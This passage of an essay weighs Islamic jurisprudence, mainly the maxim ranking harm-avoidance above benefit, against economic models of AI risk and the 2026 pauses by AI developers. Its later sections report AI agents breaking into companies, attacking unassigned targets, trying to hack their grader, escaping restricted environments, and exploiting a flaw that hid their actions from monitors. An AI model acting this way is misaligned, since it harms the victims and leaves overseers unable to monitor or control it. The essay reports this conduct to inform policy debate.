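The effect of a pause on the risk is also uncertain, and that favours going ahead. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or secret government programmes, or faster computers might pile up during the pause, so that AI advanced in one dangerous leap when it ended. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a year's pause lowers the risk by half a percentage point, a 20% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, and a 50% chance that it has no effect. On average the pause lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage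 points, less than the 0.075 needed to justify it.

Counting future generations makes a large difference in the table because a catastrophe would prevent them from existing, while most of them would still have the cures after a year's delay. Islamic law has some precedent for counting people not yet born. When Muslim armies conquered Iraq, 'Umar refused to divide the farmland among the soldiers and taxed it instead, so that later Muslims would also benefit. But 'Umar expected those people to be born, so he did not have to decide whether it would be a loss if they never were. A jurist who found that question too abstract could still count the protection of lineage, one of the five necessities, as an extra reason to avoid extinction.

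A threshold changes the answer most abruptly. Suppose the risk is 0.5%, a year's work would reduce it to 0.1%, and the jurist ignores anything below 1%. Multiplying the reduction in risk by the number of lives at stake gives an expected 32 million lives saved by the delay, more than five times as many as it would lose. The jurist counts none of these and refuses to delay. If a new study put the risk at 1.1%, he would have to count the whole danger, although the evidence had hardly changed.

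### Jones on growth and extinction

The calculation leaves out money. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% Americans are used to, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI.

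Under Jones's rule, people should continue with AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of catastrophe is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He puts that value at about six for the average American today, since policymakers value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If AI brings 10% growth, a yearly risk of 1% gives a ratio of 10, so people should start. A risk of 2% gives a ratio of 5, so they should not start at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

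How long people should keep using AI depends on how much they gain from getting richer. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich that person already is. On that assumption, if AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should use it for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would run a one in three chance of extinction.

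Jones thinks it more reasonable to assume that wellbeing has a ceiling. In his middle case, someone at today's average American income already has six sevenths of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could give them. On that assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

His second model has a single decision, whether to adopt AI, and a single risk that comes with adopting it. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking under three assumptions about how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises.

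| Benefit of AI | Value of income falls slowly (no ceiling in practice) | Falls faster (middle case) | Falls fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the middle case, unlimited wealth is worth a risk of only 7.1%. It would raise a person's wellbeing by at most one sixth, and ordinary growth would bring much of that anyway. But if AI brought 10% growth and also halved death rates, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, a risk of 29% would be worth taking. Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from a catastrophe are "in the same units", while extra money is worth less to people the more they have. The jurists had a similar reason for ranking life above property, and for thinking that the poor gain more from a dinar than the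 rich.

When Jones gives the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk in the middle case falls to 3.1% if AI brings only unlimited wealth, but rises above 90% if it also halves death rates. It rises because society in his model must adopt AI now or never, so refusing would mean that every later generation dies younger than it might have. A pause deprives only the people who die while it lasts, so his highest figures are not an argument against pausing. Jones himself says it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk.

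In a post about *'The AI Dilemma'* for non-economists, Tom Houlden extended its model to cover pauses. He added a correction in August 2025 because an error in his code had hidden better solutions. The corrected version showed that some pauses he had put at zero should be longer.

Jones also makes an assumption that al-Ghazali would have rejected. Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people feel the two are not equal, and that a model reflecting this would be more cautious. Al-Ghazali's condition that the interest be universal depends on the same view. He would let the defenders kill to save the whole community, but he would not let the passengers on the ship kill to save themselves.

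In his 2025 paper, Jones asked how much a society should spend on reducing the risk if it builds AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US GDP per person. In his baseline case, where spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Spending little or nothing makes sense mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. None of these figures includes the value of future generations. A jurist would place this spending under al-'Izz's first step, looking for a way to avert the harm while keeping the benefit.

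### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom counts years of life and leaves money out. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He makes this comparison because everyone alive today will die, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure ageing.

In his simplest model, people live 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old for ever, and so live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once then lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

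These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, and calculates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the work removes half each year, it is 2.6 years. At the slower rate, the best delay is 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50% and zero for a starting risk of 5%.

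The eight-month answer comes from comparing the deaths a delay would prevent with the deaths that would occur during it. A year's work would cut the 20% risk by two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, and four fifths of them would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch. That is also about two points, so waiting gains very little.

But the 2.5% is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly so that people live 40 more years on average. By his count of 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, because so many people are young. A one-year delay would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as his model assumes, and the best delay would be longer than in his tables.

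His answers also depend on other assumptions. When he discounts future years by 3% a year, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth annually justifies a wait of 2.6 years instead of eight months. At the same discount rate, he concludes that people should never launch if the risk is 50% and safety work makes no progress. He also admits that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and when he allows for this caution, the best delays mostly get longer.

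Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing the system. He would base the length of the pause on safety test results.

A jurist would probably question the 1,400 years first, because nobody has yet cured ageing. Al-Qaradawi's rule against counting imagined harms would be unfair if it allowed imagined benefits to count. If the jurist counted only the 20 extra years, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would be 33%, still far above AI researchers' median estimate of the risk.

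Bostrom also explicitly considers only people alive now, setting aside the interests of future generations. He says that other factors matter too and that his results do not by themselves imply a policy. He acknowledges that his earlier work showed that very long delays could be right if all possible future people count. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

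Bostrom argues that, among living people, the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the optimal delay. Al-'Izz also put the interests of the poor before those of the rich, but he was deciding who should receive a benefit, whereas acting on Bostrom's argument would expose the poor to a risk of death they had not agreed to.

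The comparison with surgery has the same weakness. A heart patient can refuse the operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would have refused it. Classical jurists held that a surgeon who operates without permission is liable for any harm he causes, even if he is competent and means well.

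## What Muslim scholars and councils have said about AI

The Islamic councils that have ruled on AI have mostly dealt with dangers more immediate than extinction. They most often consider whether a believer may get religious rulings from a chatbot. Their answers are still relevant to a pause because they show whether and how today's jurists apply the maxim when a new technology brings both good and harm.

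### Three kinds of balancing

The fullest treatment is *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), which the Yaqeen Institute published in June 2026. It adapts the jurisprudence of balancing (*fiqh al-muwazanat*) to AI. Three of its five authors trained in computer science or electrical engineering, and one of these, AbuTaleb, also studied at a seminary. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues think Muslim scholars responded to social media too late, after people had formed their habits, and they want to judge AI while its design can still change.

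A Muslim school may have money for AI tutors or for tools that help preserve Arabic, but not for both. The paper calls this choice balancing benefits, and it would put obligations before recommendations and benefits to many people before benefits to few. Balancing harms means choosing the lesser evil. The paper's example is a Muslim-majority country deciding whether to ban facial recognition. A ban might hamper the police, who say the technology helps them find missing children, but allowing it risks the kind of surveillance China has used against the Uyghurs. The paper leaves that choice to scholars.

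They think that in most cases one system produces inseparable benefits and harms, so the jurist has to weigh them against each other. Social media algorithms, for example, connect Muslims with scholars abroad but also promote addiction and spread falsehoods about Islam.

Choices between two harms are harder to distinguish from choices between a harm and a benefit than this suggests, and the maxim applies only to the second kind. AbuTaleb and colleagues call finding missing children a benefit, yet they treat the facial recognition case as a choice between harms. They also treat the Prophet's decision not to rebuild the Ka'ba as a choice between harms, while defenders of the maxim read it as a conflict between harm and benefit.

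### Five conditions and the bare maxim

AbuTaleb and colleagues set five conditions for anyone doing this weighing. Each condition has classical roots, though AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that the list is modern.

1. The jurist must know the objectives of the law, meaning the protection of the five necessities, and he must know the main maxims.
2. He must check that an old legal category really fits the new thing (*tahqiq al-manat*), for instance whether an AI system is only a tool.
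3. He must understand the facts (*fiqh al-waqi'*), including how the models work and what they do to jobs and relationships.
4. He must consider consequences (*i'tibar al-ma'alat*). An AI tutor may help children now but leave them less able to think for themselves.
5. He must decide which problems come first (*fiqh al-awlawiyyat*), judging by how many people a problem affects, how severe and how certain it is, and whether people have an alternative to AI.

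The paper states the maxim under the first condition, without the qualification that harm and benefit be comparable. On its account, a jurist who finds "significant risks of harm" in a useful AI system must put preventing them first, even if people then lose what the system would have given them. Its example is a system that would improve children's education but might expose them to harmful content.

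Taken literally, this would forbid many uses of AI, since they also hold that most uses mix benefit with harm. The word "significant" sets a minimum for the harm, however large the benefit is. Al-'Izz would first have asked whether the school could filter the content. If it could not, he would have asked how many children were likely to see it, how bad it was, and how much the pupils stood to learn.

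In practice the authors weigh harms against benefits. Their model for cases that involve both is the Qur'anic verse on wine and gambling, and the one ruling they work through depends on a similar comparison.

Their rule on certainty is that "definite harms take precedence over speculative benefits", which is sensible when the harm and the benefit are about the same size. But a volunteer in a vaccine trial accepts a definite sore arm for a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated, and few people would stop him. The rule also doesn't cover the main dispute over frontier AI, where the catastrophe and many of the cures are both uncertain.

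For uncertain harms, the paper relies on the principle of blocking the means, which would let jurists restrict an application that could lead to greater harms, even if those harms are neither immediate nor certain. It concludes that people must hold back when a harm is "credible and far-reaching", even if they lose a speculative benefit. A supporter of a pause could use this argument, but would have to show that a catastrophe is credible and that the cures are still speculative.

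### Whether AI may issue fatwas

The paper's worked example is AI that issues fatwas. There are about 1.9 billion Muslims and too few qualified scholars, and the paper acknowledges that many Muslims living as minorities would have no guidance at all without a chatbot. A chatbot can also fit its answer to the questioner's school of law and level of knowledge, search legal literature for precedents that a scholar might miss, and give consistent answers on questions that scholars have settled.

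They also list four harms. The first is that AI misjudges the context of a case. In a 2024 study, AI legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 34 per cent of the time. Newer models rarely invent citations, but they still apply precedents to cases they don't fit, which is harder to spot. The second is that AI can't perceive a questioner's spiritual state, as a good mufti tries to. The third is that AI may gradually recast Islamic law in secular terms, because its training data is mostly English and Western. The fourth is that if anyone can prompt a machine for a ruling, people may come to trust rulings that no trained scholar has examined.

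The paper classes wider access to guidance as an improvement, the lowest of the three ranks, because a delayed fatwa is usually only an inconvenience. False guidance, however, damages religion, the first of the five necessities. The paper concludes that the harm far outweighs the benefit, and if that is right, its argument does not need the maxim.

The ranking is the weakest step. It fits a man in Cairo who could telephone a mufti and would rather not, but not a convert who has no scholar within reach. Someone who can't find out how to pray or divide an inheritance suffers real hardship, and hardship makes an interest a need. The ruling could still hold, since false guidance would hurt the convert too. But it would then depend on how often AI is wrong, and jurists would have to reconsider it as the models improved.

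AbuTaleb and colleagues rule that AI must not issue fatwas on its own, derive new rulings or apply general rules to one person's circumstances. They allow it to help qualified scholars with research and to pass on settled knowledge, which they say even a child can do by reading from a book. They want committees of scholars and technical experts to check AI tools before any Muslim organisation uses them in a religious setting.

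### A tool that its makers can control

The paper does not discuss an AI catastrophe or a pause. The dangers it names include bias, lost jobs, surveillance, autonomous weapons, heavy energy use and the concentration of power in a few mostly American companies. To reduce dependence on those companies, it proposes that Muslim countries build their own computing centres and models, so its remedy for the concentration of power involves more AI development. It comes closest to discussing restraint at the frontier when it says that the American developer Anthropic has retreated from unilateral safety limits, which it gives as an example of how competition discourages caution.

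Their account of liability may help explain the omission. They regard an AI system as a tool that cannot bear guilt, so they trace any harm to the people who designed, released or used it. In Islamic law, someone who directly causes harm is liable even if his act was lawful, while someone who causes it indirectly is liable if his act was not permissible and its link to the harm is well established. They reject comparisons between an AI model and a child or a trained dog, because developers can constrain a model with guardrails, checks and human approval. In their view, harm generally comes from releasing an immature system into a risky setting, often for profit.

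People who want a halt usually doubt that developers will be able to control much stronger models. Liability gives developers a good reason to control their models if they can, but the threat of damages will make much less difference if they can't, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or claim them.

### What the councils have ruled

The ruling with the widest reach is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Academy belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an intergovernmental body of mostly Muslim-majority states. The Academy's council met in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025. Before ruling, it reviewed the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World*, produced by ICESCO (the Islamic world's educational, scientific and cultural organisation) and SDAIA (the Saudi authority for data and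 AI). 53 of ICESCO's member countries had approved the charter that March.

The council ruled that people may develop and use AI by default, subject to six conditions. The purpose, funding and results must be lawful. AI must not insult religion, it must protect information and people's rights, and its use must be honest and transparent. The other two conditions, which concern harm more directly, are that AI "must serve to bring benefit and prevent harm" and that it must not threaten individuals, society or national security.

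The council did not cite the maxim. It asked for benefit and for the prevention of harm without ranking them, and it mentioned "numerous benefits" and "potential harms" without listing any. A supporter of a pause would probably cite the condition on security, since a model that might kill everyone plainly threatens society. But the council did not say how likely a threat must be. If a remote possibility counted, the condition would forbid almost any powerful technology, which is hard to reconcile with permission by default.

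Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta starts from the same default in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, citing the Qur'an's statement that God has put everything in the heavens and on earth at people's service. Its muftis nevertheless forbid Muslims to rely on AI for a fatwa, because its answers may be wrong or contradict established rulings and it cannot account for changing circumstances. They cite two maxims: a means takes the same ruling as its end, and a ruling depends on whether its cause is present. Their source is al-'Izz's *al-Fawa'id*, the abridgement that also contains his rules for weighing harm against benefit, but they use neither those rules nor the priority of averting harm. Since they object to what "current applications" lack, a much better application could in principle change the ruling.

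*The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs*, an undated fatwa from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, allows AI to produce copies and recitations of the Qur'an. It explains that new things are permissible unless they involve something such as harm to others or a violation of their rights. *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta Bans Use of AI Tools Like ChatGPT*, published by iAfrica, reports a further ruling against relying entirely on AI to interpret the Qur'an, which the institution fears would expose scripture to conjecture and misrepresentation. The ruling is narrower than the headline, since it leaves room for readers who check AI against the recognised commentaries. Egypt's Grand Mufti, ‘Ayyad, takes a similar view of tools in general in *Resolving Family Issues*, where he writes that the Prophet taught Muslims to use the available means for human well-being rather than reject them.

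In Indonesia, the national news agency ANTARA reports that scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, a very large Muslim organisation, reached a similar conclusion at their national conference. They said Muslims may ask AI religious questions but may not follow its answers as guidance. The Indonesian Ulema Council has condemned an AI-generated video of "the first day in hell", in a public statement rather than a fatwa. According to Salsabila's *Indonesia’s Ulema Council Condemns Controversial AI-Generated Content Depicting Hell*, the council called the video misleading and feared that it would make people more tolerant of religious mockery. The council does not oppose AI in general. In July 2026, Universitas Indonesia agreed to help it build "MUI GPT", which will give people access to information about fatwas, according to the university's *FMIPA UI and MUI Establish Partnership to Advance Data Science*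 (2026).

*The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from Universiti Malaysia Kelantan, likewise allows AI to support research but not to act as a mufti. This is a university's opinion, without the standing of a state fatwa.

Qatar has applied the distinction between issuing a ruling and passing one on. IslamOnline's *Katara Tech Forum 2026* (2026) describes a service that the country's ministry of religious endowments presented in Doha on 8 July. Users ask questions on WhatsApp or Telegram in their own dialect, and the program searches more than 400,000 verified fatwas for an answer. It refers new and complex questions to a human mufti. The ministry claims that 99 per cent of users are satisfied, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who need to ask for a ruling usually can't tell whether the answer is correct.

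WAM's *UAE Council for Fatwa Chairman highlights strong ties with Morocco* (2026) reports that the chairman, Abdullah bin Bayyah, also warned of inaccurate and misattributed rulings in a speech in Rabat on 20 October. He proposed that the Emirati and Moroccan councils jointly monitor religious content made by AI. He described three steps for reaching institutional fatwas in general: diagnosing the question, assessing it in law and considering the consequences. His examples were Covid-19, DNA paternity tests and protein from insects.

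### Academic work and the benefits it accepts

Several academic writers test AI against the objectives of Islamic law, and AbuTaleb and colleagues combine these objectives with the maxims. Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, hold that AI accords with the objectives when it improves health care, education or access to finance, and conflicts with them when it invades privacy, perpetuates bias or disrupts society. They also worry that people who let an algorithm decide will stop making the deliberate choices for which God holds them responsible. This test separates good uses from bad quite well, but one general-purpose model can be put to all of them, and a jurist would still have to weigh the benefits against the harms.

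The difficulty is clearer in education, where AI can both strengthen and weaken the same interest, the intellect. *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Issues* (Mustapha, Kamaruddin and Che Haron, 2025) surveyed 67 students at the University of Malaya and found that 95.5% relied on AI in their studies. AI can teach each student individually, but students who depend on it may plagiarise and stop thinking for themselves. Ranking the five necessities cannot settle a conflict within one of them. The paper proposes a code of conduct for students based on verification, virtue, intellect, integrity and consciousness of God. Akmal's *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Fatwa* takes a similar approach to muftis, who may use AI to find evidence and map scholarly opinion if they make the final decision themselves and follow a principle of caution.

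The table lists the main uses that these scholars and institutions accept, with the safeguard that each of them attaches.

| Use of AI | Benefit | Safeguard | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching legal texts | scholars find precedents they might miss | scholars do all the reasoning | AbuTaleb and colleagues |
| Teaching settled rulings | more people learn the basics | prominent disclaimers and regular review by scholars | AbuTaleb and colleagues |
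| Making copies and recitations of the Qur'an | easier memorisation | official review before use | Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta |
| Finding existing fatwas by chat | wider access to verified answers | human muftis take the new questions | Qatar's ministry, as IslamOnline reports |
| Studying at university | individual teaching | students verify answers and do their own work | Mustapha and colleagues |

In each row the safeguard is meant to remove most of the harm, so nobody has to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm. This is al-'Izz's first step, securing the benefit and averting the harm together. We can therefore learn little from these examples about what the same people would do if a serious harm remained after every precaution. The benefits are also all less important than a cure. AbuTaleb and colleagues mention medical diagnosis as a use that protects life, but they don't weigh it against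 anything.

### Calls for a halt

These rulings come from the Fiqh Academy, Dar Al-Ifta in Egypt and Nahdlatul Ulama in Indonesia, and none uses the maxim to demand a halt to frontier AI development. The official fatwa bodies of Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait are not among the sources, and one of them, or an individual mufti, may have ruled differently.

Muslim leaders who speak about AI at a global level have asked for governance. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the Muslim Council of Elders, chaired by the Grand Imam of al-Azhar in Cairo, called for a global framework based on justice, responsibility, transparency and human dignity (Gulf News, *Muslim Council of Elders joins UN-led global dialogue in Geneva*). The Council is also working on a global charter for the ethics of AI. Its general adviser, Mohamed Abdelsalam, said that AI should contribute to development,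 peace and prosperity.

Some religious leaders have gone much further by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures and calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The institute's reasons range from lost livelihoods, freedom and dignity to human extinction. A Muslim could sign for these reasons without consulting a jurist, so a signature alone would not show whether the signer thought Islamic law required a ban.

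The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who may not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Fiqh Academy and Dar Al-Ifta put it on the objector, because they allow a new technology until someone identifies a harm or another ground for forbidding it. A jurist who supports the ban could cite al-'Izz, who advised against going ahead with something whose benefits and harms are hidden. An opponent could cite the Mejelle, which gives no weight to mere supposition. They would disagree about whether a small chance of extinction is an identified harm or only a supposition, and neither the Academy nor Dar Al-Ifta has ruled on that.

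## Whether the maxim favours a pause

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real companies, and the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each held back some of their strongest work. These events made it a less abstract question whether a small chance of catastrophe is an identified harm or a mere supposition.

### The pauses and calls of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that lists the extra safeguards it must add as its models reach set levels of capability and risk (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The company had also pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause unless it had a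 significant lead over its competitors.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that a week later 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of the whole frontier.

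OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for caution: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical.

Anthropic's chief executive then asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower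 pace within nine hours.

Later that month an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also cancelled the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

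On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law on frontier AI. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

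In the same essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development across the whole field "both infeasible and undesirable", and says he wants to slow it down instead. But his own company conditionally paused one stage of its training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued, and that he will extend the pause if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January.

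### Harms on record and harms forecast

A jurist would first want to know what has gone wrong. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the attack on Hugging Face and several other incidents. Claude broke into three organisations, which Anthropic discovered when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Google's Gemini broke into three companies, and Meta's Muse into one. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

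These are real harms to people who had not consented to them, but they are small. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal.

The four companies' break-ins all happened while somebody was testing a model, not after its release, which matters for what a pause should cover. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented any of these break-ins.

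Both the catastrophe and the largest benefit are still forecasts. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He reasons that the agents already attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program grading them, so more capable agents with the same tendencies could do far more. He also lists bioterrorism and loss of control among the risks. As for the benefit, he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

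Under the Ottoman code, a neighbour cannot have a high window closed merely because someone might climb a ladder and look in. By analogy, a complaint against frontier AI could no longer be dismissed as mere supposition after 2026, when AI systems were seen behaving in the way people had feared, though how more capable systems would behave is still unknown.

How much the incidents prove depends on why they happened. Meta blamed a misconfiguration, and Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords. If careless engineering explains most of the break-ins, better engineering may be enough, but if the models tend to pursue a goal by whatever route is open, a stronger model will find routes that engineers have not thought of. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the danger is real either way. He is right, but a jurist choosing between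 safeguards and a pause would still want to know which explanation is correct.

### Keeping the benefit without the harm

Al-'Izz would first ask whether people can have the cures without the danger, and to some extent they can. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps chemists design drugs, and it cannot write malware or plan an attack. Hospitals could also keep using their current general models during a pause on training. A jurist who wanted cures and feared a catastrophe would put money into specialised medical systems first, whatever he decided about frontier AI.

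He could not be sure how much of the benefit this would save. A program that predicts protein shapes will not be enough if curing a disease such as Alzheimer's takes a system that can read the whole biology literature, form hypotheses and direct a research programme.

Developers can also try to contain the strong model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. It tests this containment by ordering teams of its strongest models to escape. The Tribune reports that during the September pause such agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

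However, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Containment therefore resembles the partition in the window case, except that people are still finding weaknesses in it.

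So al-'Izz's first step only partly succeeds. It still rules out carrying on without safeguards, because safeguards preserve most of the benefit and remove some of the harm. The remaining choice is between going ahead with imperfect safeguards and waiting for better ones.

### Four options under four versions of the maxim

To *continue* means to train and release stronger models at the pace set by competition. To *continue with safeguards* is roughly what Amodei calls pacing, with outside evaluators, tests and waiting periods but no general stop. To *pause until conditions are met* means to suspend training until then. A *halt* has no end date. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence is close to a halt in practice, because its conditions could take decades to meet.

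The table gives the verdict on each option under four versions of the maxim. The verdicts are based on the assumptions that the catastrophe is likely enough to count, that a pause would make it less likely, and that delayed cures are lost benefits rather than harms.

| Option | Harm always first | Harm first unless outweighed (al-Burnu) | Weighing (al-'Izz) | Benefit as the root (al-Raysuni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
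| Continue | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | rejected |
| Continue with safeguards | forbidden while a significant risk remains | permitted if the benefit outweighs the remaining harm | permitted if the benefit is larger | preferred |
| Pause until conditions are met | required | required if the harm is larger or the two are too close to tell | required if the harm is larger, and advisable while nobody knows | acceptable for a grave harm, if people can do without the benefit for a time |
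| Halt | required if no safeguard can remove the risk | only if the benefit could never outweigh the harm | only if the harm would always be larger | rejected |

If averting harm always takes priority over securing benefit, safeguards cannot justify continuing development, since Amodei himself says that nobody can reduce the risks to zero. A pause would then never end. AbuTaleb and colleagues, however, refer only to "significant" risks, so their wording would let developers resume once the risk became insignificant. A jurist who applied the maxim literally and consistently would also have to require the withdrawal of models now in service, because people already misuse them.

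Al-Burnu's rule calls for a pause when the expected harm exceeds the benefit, or when a competent jurist cannot tell which is greater. The second case seems closer to the situation in late 2026, when the risk of catastrophe has not been measured and the hoped-for cures have not been discovered. But the rule would not support a permanent halt, because the harm would lose its priority once developers had made the remaining risk clearly smaller than the benefit.

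Al-'Izz reaches almost the same conclusion by different reasoning. His advice to hold back and investigate while benefits and harms are hidden amounts to a pause for developers to run tests. If the tests showed that the benefit outweighed the harm, he would let them go ahead. But since he held that an outweighed harm is still a harm, he might say that the developers owe something to the companies their agents broke into.

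Someone who follows al-Raysuni would first consider what AI could build, and would probably tell a developer to train the model and take precautions. Al-Raysuni allows averting grave harms to take priority, but only where people can do without what they give up. A pause of some months might meet that condition. A halt would abolish the good to avoid the evil, which al-Shatibi warned against in the case of marriage.

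No version of the maxim permits developers to continue as before. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Winning is a reason to hurry, but it does not justify doing without safeguards.

The options in the middle of the table differ less than their names suggest. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. If a developer must stop whenever it can't produce the documents, continuing with safeguards becomes a pause as soon as the safeguards fail. OpenAI went from continuing with safeguards to pausing and back in 11 days. The dispute is over who decides that the conditions have been met, and how strict they should be.

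### Risky medicine

Critics can object that a rule against every significant risk would forbid much of medicine. Chemotherapy damages healthy cells, and some patients die in operations meant to save them.

This objection is sound against the bare wording, but not against anything else in the table. Al-'Izz, whom IslamOnline quotes, drew on the Prophet's saying that hardships surround Paradise and desires surround Hell. He explained that hardships are harms insofar as they hurt and desires are benefits insofar as they please, yet people rightly choose according to whether the harm or the benefit is greater. A patient who accepts chemotherapy weighs harm against benefit in the same way.

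Drug regulation offers a model for a conditional pause. Regulators keep a new drug off the market until trials show that it does more good than harm, then allow it even though it will still injure some patients. Few people would call this a ban on medicine. Like Bostrom's comparison with surgery, though, this model does not account for consent, which trial volunteers give and most people at risk from AI have not given.

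### Careless rivals

The objection that developers find most persuasive is that rivals would gain if they paused alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that agree a slowdown may be needed but cannot risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, two developers would both rather slow down together than race together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

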